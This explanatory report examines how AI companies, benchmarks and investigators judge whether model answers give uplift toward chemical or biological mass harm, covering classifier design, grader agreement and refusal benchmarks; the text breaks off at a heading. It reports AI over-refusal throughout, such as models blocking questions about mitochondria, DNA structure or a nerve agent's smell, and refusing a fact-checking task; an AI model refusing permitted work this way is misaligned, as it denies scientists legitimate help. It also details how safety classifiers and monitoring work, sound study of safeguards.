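# Who judges whether an AI answer gives real help toward chemical or biological mass harm

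## What uplift means and who is asked to judge it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about chemistry and biology for students, doctors and researchers. The same models could help someone who wants to cause mass harm. Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxins in snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples. It explains why the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, and how it later narrowed the block.

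Blocking a whole science is simple, but it shuts out the people who practise it. Companies, outside evaluators and governments therefore try to identify the answers that give real help toward chemical or biological mass harm, which they usually call uplift. Several kinds of judge assess uplift: classifiers (automated systems that label a request or answer as allowed or not), reviewers with no training in the science, language models that score other models' answers, and a small number of domain experts, who have advanced training or practice in the relevant branch of chemistry or biology.

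### A difference between two chances

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from the AI:

uplift = P(success with the AI) − P(success without the AI)

The term after the minus sign is the baseline, what the person could already do with the internet, books and other tools. The same arithmetic applies to a harmless task, such as repairing a stopped mechanical watch. Suppose 100 beginners each try this with books, videos and a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 similar beginners have the same resources plus an AI model, and 35 succeed. The uplift is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. About 20 people in the second group would have succeeded without the AI, so their successes don't count as uplift, however good the AI's advice was.

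In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. They had to get a common laboratory bacterium to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had internet access alone, and five also had ChatGPT. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group finished, compared with three in the ChatGPT group. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, but one more success in either group would have changed it by 20, and the researchers present the work as a pilot too small for statistical significance.

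In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices (people without training in the science) were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems with language models as with the internet alone. A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, because quadrupling accuracy adds 3 percentage points for someone who starts at 1% and 60 for someone who starts at 20%.

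Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK government's AI institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has applied it to changes between one model version and the next. The same paper distinguishes uplift, which implies improvement, from what statisticians call a treatment effect, which can be positive, zero or negative. The subtraction above can also give a negative result, and it should when a model lowers the chance of a working watch by confidently sending a beginner to the wrong screw.

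### Which baseline

Much of the disagreement about a given answer is over the baseline it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues let their comparison group search the web but told them to keep AI-written search summaries off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as its baseline. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, excludes from "catastrophic risk" information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

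All three exclude other AI models from the baseline, so a company cannot excuse an answer by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same one. But a baseline frozen in 2021 describes fewer real people each year, and uplift measured against it can stay high even where adding another capable model changes little.

A model can also give uplift using only public facts. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when a procedure goes wrong. A model that picks the right source out of forty has given some help, even if every sentence in its answer was already in print. The California wording does not specify whether a sorted and corrected answer is "substantially similar" in form to the scattered originals, so whoever applies it has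 to decide.

### Four questions that reviewers merge

A reviewer who calls an answer dangerous may be responding to whether it is correct, whether its subject is hazardous, whether it adds to the baseline, or who would receive it. These factors can easily vary independently.

A correct answer can give no uplift. An AI model might correctly tell a beginner to wind the watch fully before opening the case, but that advice is also in the owner's manual, so 20 in 100 beginners succeed with or without the model. Something similar may have happened in a small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight people attempted basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the company saw no sign of uplift because the internet-only group also did surprisingly well. Anthropic was right not to treat the result as strong evidence either way, because when nearly everyone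 in the comparison group succeeds, there is little room for an improvement to show.

The largest published separation of correctness from uplift comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans in four weapons domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), some with a pre-release model and some with ordinary web search. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then graded them. They rated the instruction as equal to that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. Every domain passed the study's 10% mark, so a reviewer who checked only whether the work read like an expert's would have raised the alarm in all four. The researchers counted a result as uplift only if scores rose by a statistically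 significant amount of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological domain met that test, and Amazon says it added safeguards there and retested before wider release.

The correctness of a model's answer is also a poor measure of how much it helps the person using it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

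The hazard of the subject is the easiest thing for an untrained reader to see, which may be why it tends to crowd out other considerations. An essay on the history of a watch's mainspring, which can cut a finger if it escapes, helps nobody remove it, while a dull question about screwdriver sizes may help a beginner reach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a project on a highly dangerous virus in which investigators estimated that Claude's contribution was mostly clerical. They saw no contradiction in rating the research as a serious concern and the uplift as limited.

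Uplift also depends very much on what the recipient is missing. Suppose a trained watchmaker has spent a week on a watch that stops once a minute, always at the same second. The AI replies with one sentence, telling the watchmaker to look for a damaged tooth on the fourth wheel, which turns once a minute. If that raises the watchmaker's chance of repairing the watch from 30% to 90%, that sentence has given 60 percentage points of uplift. A beginner who cannot tell the fourth wheel from the third and owns no tweezers gains nothing from it. The length, detail and apparent completeness of an answer are therefore weak guides to its uplift.

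Careful evaluators therefore specify who would receive the help. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly separate help that lets a novice create a known threat from help that lets an expert develop a new one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also covers organised groups, insiders and states. Well-resourced groups may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a modest gain can matter more for them because they have the staff and equipment to use it.

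Studies also define "novice" differently. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for three of their four domains, OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had studied English or philosophy. The same answer could give real uplift to one of these groups and none to another.

### Two settings for judgment

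Judges face these questions in testing before a model's release, when the company is deciding whether and how to offer it, and in live use, when members of the public talk to it.

| Setting | Step | Who judges | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | Screening | A classifier | Whether to allow the exchange, block it or send it to a weaker model |
| Live use | Review | Company staff | Whether a flag deserves a closer look |
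| Live use | Investigation | Threat investigators | What the user is doing, and whether to ban the account or alert others |
| Before release | Grading | Human graders or a language model, using a rubric | What score each answer or plan earns |
| Before release | Expert assessment | Domain experts | Whether the help is sound and would matter |
| Before release | Decision | Company leadership, with advice from a safety group | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |

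In live use, a classifier checks exchanges first because nothing else is fast enough. When it flags an exchange as needing blocking or further review, Anthropic reroutes the request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. The classifier's decisions already reflect human judgment, because it learned from rules that staff wrote and that experts inside and outside the company commented on. People also make judgments afterwards. In one case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, a first review found both the research and the institution behind it worrying, and Anthropic opened an investigation that ended in account bans. OpenAI lists a similar set of tools: classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations.

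Testing before release is slower and uses more kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined automated tests with two uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help. Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score. In the Amazon study, at least two technical experts and two experts on the operations of violent groups scored every plan, and another expert stepped in when the scores differed too much, for instance by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

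The results then go to people who did not do the grading. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The question is whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and warns that its automated evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot by themselves establish that it has.

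An investigator sees a real user with a real project but has no comparison group, and so must imagine what that user would have managed without the AI. A trial has a comparison group, but its participants are volunteers acting a part. In either setting, nobody can observe uplift by reading a single answer, because uplift is the difference between the chance of success with the AI and the chance without it, and the answer reveals neither.

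### Wrong flags, missed flags and agreement

Counting a classifier's errors requires first deciding what it should flag. Anthropic does this by setting a scope. A false positive is a flag on content outside that scope, and a false negative is content inside it that the classifier misses. Fable 5's scope includes dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so when the classifier stops an honest virologist, Anthropic counts the flag as correct, though the virologist would surely call it a mistake.

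Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of material that is very likely benign, accepting more false positives to reduce false negatives, which could be catastrophic. Its August 2026 update shrank that margin and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The remaining false positives can affect people who do no laboratory work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check his own review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he finished the job by hand. How many flags are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are dangerous.

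Counting errors requires someone who knows the right answer. Often nobody does, and the fallback is to check whether judges agree. But when flags are rare, the raw agreement rate makes judges look more reliable than they are. For example, two reviewers might read the same 100 answers about watch repair and each flag 10 that would let a beginner do something otherwise out of reach. Even if they flagged none of the same answers, they would still agree on the 80 that neither flagged.

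| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A does not flag** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 flagged answers and 85 unflagged ones, which makes 90%. But two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree often too. Both would flag the same answer 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

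kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These reviewers scored a little under 0.5. The table shows that they agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged 50 answers, and they had agreed on 45 flagged and 45 unflagged, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. A report that gives only the percentage hides this difference.

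Many reports have given readers too little information about how answers were graded. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, under which developers would state who the human graders were, how far they agreed, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or other automated graders. Even strong agreement between graders, measured by a high kappa, would not show that their judgments were accurate. Two reviewers who flag only the answers that mention a mainspring will agree perfectly, and both will miss the sentence about the fourth wheel.

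## How automated classifiers decide what to block

A classifier has to decide whether to block an answer while the model is still writing it, without looking anything up or consulting an expert. People therefore make most of the judgments about uplift beforehand, when they decide what to forbid and produce the classifier's training examples.

### From written rules to a verdict

Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers in some detail. The design starts with what the company calls a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

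A constitution for watch repair might permit questions about the history of the mainspring and forbid instructions for removing one. If a watch owner asks how to tell whether a mainspring has broken, a good answer overlaps with the forbidden instructions. The people writing the rules have to decide whether to permit or forbid that answer for everyone who asks.

Developers then turn the rules into training examples. Because dangerous conversations are rare and users' conversations are private, they have a language model write artificial ones, some permitted and some forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first version, recommends removing refusals and off-topic text from this material. A model asked to write a forbidden exchange sometimes produces a refusal instead, and labeling that refusal "harmful" would train the classifier incorrectly. The paper also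 advises developers to check that "benign" examples from automated testing are not too close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden. This makes the training data cleaner, but it may leave the classifier with few examples of the borderline questions that working biologists routinely ask.

Live screening happens in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a first stage called a linear probe. It costs almost nothing to run because it reuses numbers, called activations, that the model computes anyway as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

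probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the sums over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Their training method therefore puts most weight on the points where the probe's score is highest, so low scores on a harmless opening add little penalty.

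When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the question and answer together, since an answer can be hard to interpret alone. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic over a month. The first stage can be oversensitive because escalation does not interrupt the user, and the researchers found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first is a topic filter that picks out anything related to biology, and its second judges whether that material is dangerous.

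Someone then has to choose the score at which the system acts. For several test versions, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Because the refusal rate depends partly on this setting, a low rate doesn't by itself show that the classifier classifies conversations accurately. Above the chosen score, the system can stop the answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or let the exchange continue and flag it for review.

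### Where expert knowledge enters

Experts mostly comment on the rules and check the results. Much of the labelling in between is automatic. Cunningham and colleagues trained one probe on labels from another classifier, which had learned from artificial exchanges. A misjudgment in the rules can pass through every later stage without a chemist or biologist seeing it.

The fullest public account of experts shaping a classifier concerns nuclear weapons, where secrecy keeps a private company from knowing everything it would need to. Anthropic built this classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and with the department's laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing, in a secure environment, whether Claude models would give dangerous help. They then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations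 about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples NNSA had supplied. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. They repeated this process several times. In its account, Anthropic does not report how often NNSA's specialists agreed with one another.

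In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons of any kind are rare in live traffic. Zero false positives is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test included 100 benign prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

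In live use, the classifier produced some false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons back in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught the mistake in a later step that summarises many flagged conversations and reviews them together. One conversation about a country's nuclear programme may look odd, but the news easily explains a cluster of similar ones in the same week. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

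### What a flag rate leaves out

Anthropic's first classifiers, in 2025, refused 0.38% of live traffic. The version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 would have refused 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. They measured this rate by running the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025.

Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop, but the two figures are not directly comparable. When the researchers ran a version of the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop closer to a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system used much less computing power and resisted attacks better than either.

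A flag rate counts both correct and mistaken flags, and it leaves out the harmful exchanges the classifier missed. For example, suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
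| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 54 is correct, although the classifier is very accurate by most standards. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would barely change the proportion of correct flags, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would raise it to about one in six.

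The overall flag rate in this example doesn't show whether the classifier is good or useless. The rate is 0.051%, and it would have been 0.050% if the classifier had missed every harmful exchange.

The example also shows the value of a second review. If reviewers cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, about 50 false and 90 true flags would remain. But they would have to examine more than 5,000 exchanges, and if the system blocks first and reviews later, harmless users will already have been denied answers.

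Most people asking a chatbot about code or cooking will never trigger a biology classifier, so an average over all traffic understates how often people asking about biology are wrongly blocked. If 1% of the 10 million exchanges concerned biology and all the false flags fell among them, the rate for biology would be 5%, a hundred times the overall rate. The problem is worse for researchers who use AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, because one block can end the task. With a 5% chance of a block at each of 20 independent steps, about 64% of tasks would fail.

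Flag rates for different products may not count the same thing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure cannot be compared with the 0.05%. Silicon Canals reported that the system sent the question "What are mitochondria" to a weaker model, and that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling saw the classifier fire in sessions containing only the word "Hello".

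### Do refusals follow the hazard?

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's traffic, so they send models questions with known labels and count the refusals. The results are only as meaningful as the labels, and three biology benchmarks published in 2026 use quite different labeling methods.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 research tasks written by 14 subject-matter experts. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published studies, and they often contain alarming words such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional requests that resemble real research but conceal a hazard that becomes clear only after some technical analysis. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets the model use tools.

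The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazards. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, so a model that refused more hazards almost always refused more routine tasks too. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology. The data fit that conclusion, but the 16 configurations cover only ten models from four companies, so they are far from 16 independent observations. A company that made its models more cautious about all biology would also produce the same pattern.

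Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, a classifier that can stop a request before the model has reasoned about it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The researchers also asked models to judge whether each task should go ahead, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13% when they were asked to do the tasks. The filters still blocked so many requests that there were few reasoned decisions to count, and Wintermute and colleagues call the result preliminary.

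The 14 experts supplied the labels and reviewed one another's tasks for technical accuracy and suitability. The paper reports no agreement score. It also warns that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that no single refusal level is correct. A 74% refusal rate therefore measures strictness and cannot be read directly as a 74% error rate.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule, with almost no human involvement, to label 141 protein design prompts as benign, borderline or dual-use. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Within each set the task stays the same and only the target protein changes, which determines the label. A human protein with no biosecurity annotation is benign. A protein is borderline if it comes from an organism that is on a World Health Organization priority list or needs high-containment laboratories. The dual-use tier covers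 toxins and organisms that need the highest containment or are on the US government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regulates most strictly.

In May 2026 the researchers put the prompts to 19 models, five times each. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To find out whether a model was refusing the right things, they used Youden's J, which subtracts the false positive rate from the true positive rate:

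J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A J of 1 means the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. A J of 0 means it refuses both at the same rate, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0.

| Model | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
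| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts of any model and hardly distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh for refusals but separated the tiers best. J can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are. The hypothetical classifier in the table of 10 million exchanges has a J of about 0.95, yet 53 of every 54 of its flags are wrong.

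J also depends on which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts without one, which they thought any well-adjusted model should refuse. When these replace the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. The model refuses flagrant requests and lets most dual-use research through, which some companies would consider the correct policy.

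A rule determined the tiers, so there was no agreement between people to measure. The paper reports a high agreement score of 0.887 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. That score measures agreement among three language models on whether a response was a refusal, so it is not evidence about whether the tiers are right.

A rule is consistent, but it is based on the target and not on what the answer would add. Both papers include an example request to design a protein that binds a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues' example uses snake venom, resembles antivenom research and counts as routine, while Weidener and colleagues' example uses a bacterial toxin and counts as dual-use. A model that treated the two requests alike would appear too strict on one benchmark or too lax on the other.

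*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three and has the most elaborate labels. It divides 542 prompts into three risk sets. The first has 249 prompts on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to catastrophe, which models should refuse to answer for nearly everyone. The second has 149 prompts about dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to the boundary, and models should always answer them.

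Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers reached consensus. This process is more demanding than those of the other two benchmarks, but the paper reports no score for how much the reviewers agreed before they conferred. Requiring consensus also tends to remove the prompts that experts disagree about, where a classifier most needs guidance. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the risk thresholds are partly subjective and that some edge cases may remain.

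In a test of 52 models, the share of high-risk and dual-use prompts refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistaken refusals were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones, so a biology student with ordinary questions would be refused less often than that figure suggests.

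The verdicts also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse, up from 45.5%. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from the provider's filter, and its answers to harmless questions barely changed. A published refusal rate therefore describes a model and its filters on the date of the test.

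None of these benchmarks measures uplift. Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model gave a substantive answer and did not check whether the answer was correct or useful. They describe the result as an upper limit on access to information. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, adds that a refusal rate does not identify which safeguard did the work. If P is 1 when the provider's filter blocks a request and 0 when it does not, and D is the same for a safeguard that comes later, the final outcome is:

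blocked = P + (1 − P) × D

A safeguard that a customer adds after the provider's filter can act only on what the filter lets through, so it cannot reduce the share of legitimate questions the filter blocks. On one set of legitimate biology questions, provider filters blocked 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none for two rival models. In Mahato's tests with Claude Opus, only the provider's filter helped distinguish dual-use requests from benign ones, and the added safeguards contributed nothing or made the distinction slightly worse. Mahato also tried using language models to check what information remained in the answers, but none passed the reliability tests, and he concludes that his evidence does not support any claim about reduced biological risk.

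### Chemistry

Chemistry has fewer such tests, but one from August 2026 covers more recent models. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models how to make 282 molecules, of which 50 were benign. The rest were chemical weapons, explosives, poisons, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport. The researchers based their labels largely on official lists, such as those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration and the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty, and recorded a source for each controlled molecule. As with RefusalBench, no experts independently rated the hazards, so there is no measure of how well experts would agree on them.

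The index is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of benign requests a model answers and the average share of controlled requests it refuses, so a model scores well only if both are high. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% and Fable 5 about 84%, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro near 75%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every request involving a controlled molecule but also about 95% of the benign requests, so it scored 23%.

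Official lists serve many purposes besides preventing mass harm. The index gives sports doping the same weight as chemical weapons, so a model could lose marks for helping with a substance that endangers only the athlete who takes it. A high score shows that a model's refusals match laws and rule books fairly well, which is not quite the same as matching how much an answer would help someone cause mass harm.

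Over-refusal also occurs in much simpler chemistry. Wang and colleagues also set 800 basic questions, such as working out a molecule's weight or counting its rings. Fable 5 refused 38 of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a nerve agent has a smell, which is useful information for people who design protective equipment. Every other family of models in the test answered. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had no such refusals.

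False alarms and missed hazards sometimes have the same cause. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examines a classifier for hazardous proteins. The classifier raised three false alarms, all on proteins that came from venom or bacteria but had medical or research uses, including one that scientists use to study blood clotting. The hazardous proteins it missed were ambiguous in the same way. Moving the threshold on such a classifier reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires better information about what each protein does.

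### Over-refusal as a deliberate choice

Companies say they block too much on purpose. Fable 5, for example, has a safety margin that increases false positives to reduce catastrophic misses. Anthropic also says that making the filter precise before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous. Blocking makes sense when:

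p × (harm from answering a dangerous request) > (1 − p) × (cost of blocking a harmless one)

If allowing something dangerous does a million times as much harm as blocking something harmless, a company should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The flags in the earlier example each had a 1-in-54 chance of being correct, so a company that accepted these values would block all 5,095 and consider the 5,000 mistakes well justified.

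The harm to weigh when deciding whether to block an answer is the harm that the answer adds. An answer about mitochondria adds practically none, since every textbook covers them, so blocking it can't be justified, however much worse a missed threat is than a mistaken block. That difference in severity supports a wide margin around requests that could matter, but it supports blocking on vocabulary alone only as a stopgap while a company builds something better.

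A stricter filter does not necessarily improve safety. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* mentions structural biology among the work that the new classifier flagged. However, refusals of dual-use prompts could not rise above 100%, and the benchmark did not test the model against people actively trying to defeat its safeguards, where a stricter filter would be most likely to help.

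The problem persists in newer models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September 2026 test that asked several models about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered, including the older Opus 5. The test used a single question, but the article also reports inconsistent behaviour over a longer period, including an Opus model that declined to explain the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

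Some evidence suggests that companies can limit refusals of harmless questions without giving up protection. Between the two BioTIER runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its refusals of harmless questions barely rose. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter by rewriting its constitution to describe benign uses in detail and retraining the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

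Better rules will not settle every case, because the right answer depends partly on who is asking. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a chatbot open to anyone and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards. Anthropic now runs a trusted access programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards. For everyone else, the classifier relies almost entirely on the text of the exchange. People take over from the classifier when that text is worrying enough, as in five biology cases that Anthropic has published.

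## How investigators judge a flagged user or project

A reviewer of a flagged exchange can see what the user asked, but usually not why. To find out, companies read the rest of the conversation and the account's earlier use, and look into anything the user has disclosed about their employer, funder or purpose. Investigators have to work out what the whole project is for, who is behind it and how much the model has already contributed, whereas the classifier only checked whether one exchange fell within a forbidden subject.

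Besides the live classifier, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its threat intelligence team wrote the September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five biology projects. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It chose notable cases rather than typical ones. Outsiders cannot check its interpretation of them because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

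### Five biology projects

One investigation began with the grant application that the classifier blocked in May 2026. The application proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could have made it more dangerous. Although the researchers appeared from the paperwork to be civilians, the work was to take place at a military institute. But the disease has no licensed treatment, and similar research could lead to one. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. From those documents, the investigators inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

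A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher's plan could have produced a virus with greater pandemic potential, and their group probably had physical access to samples. But the researcher worked at a credible institution, and the same knowledge could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Classifiers kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company rated Claude's help on this project as limited and mainly clerical.

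In another case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, from hypothesis to statistical plan, in about an hour. The application was about how the virus family that includes smallpox disables immune defences, and the laboratory had ties to a state and high-containment facilities. Such knowledge can help weaken a virus or strengthen it. Because the application was explicitly about weakening one, the classifier did not block it and Claude helped throughout.

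The last two projects concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for improving them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The other redesigned several toxins by computer, also in a largely therapeutic context. Both worked within state research programmes. The same methods could produce harmful compounds, and the second researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some molecules vague in progress reports. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds, so it let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended.

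In three of the five projects, the classifier let the work through and Anthropic stepped in only afterwards. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the first project well but gives a slightly different impression of those three.

### How the company rated the help

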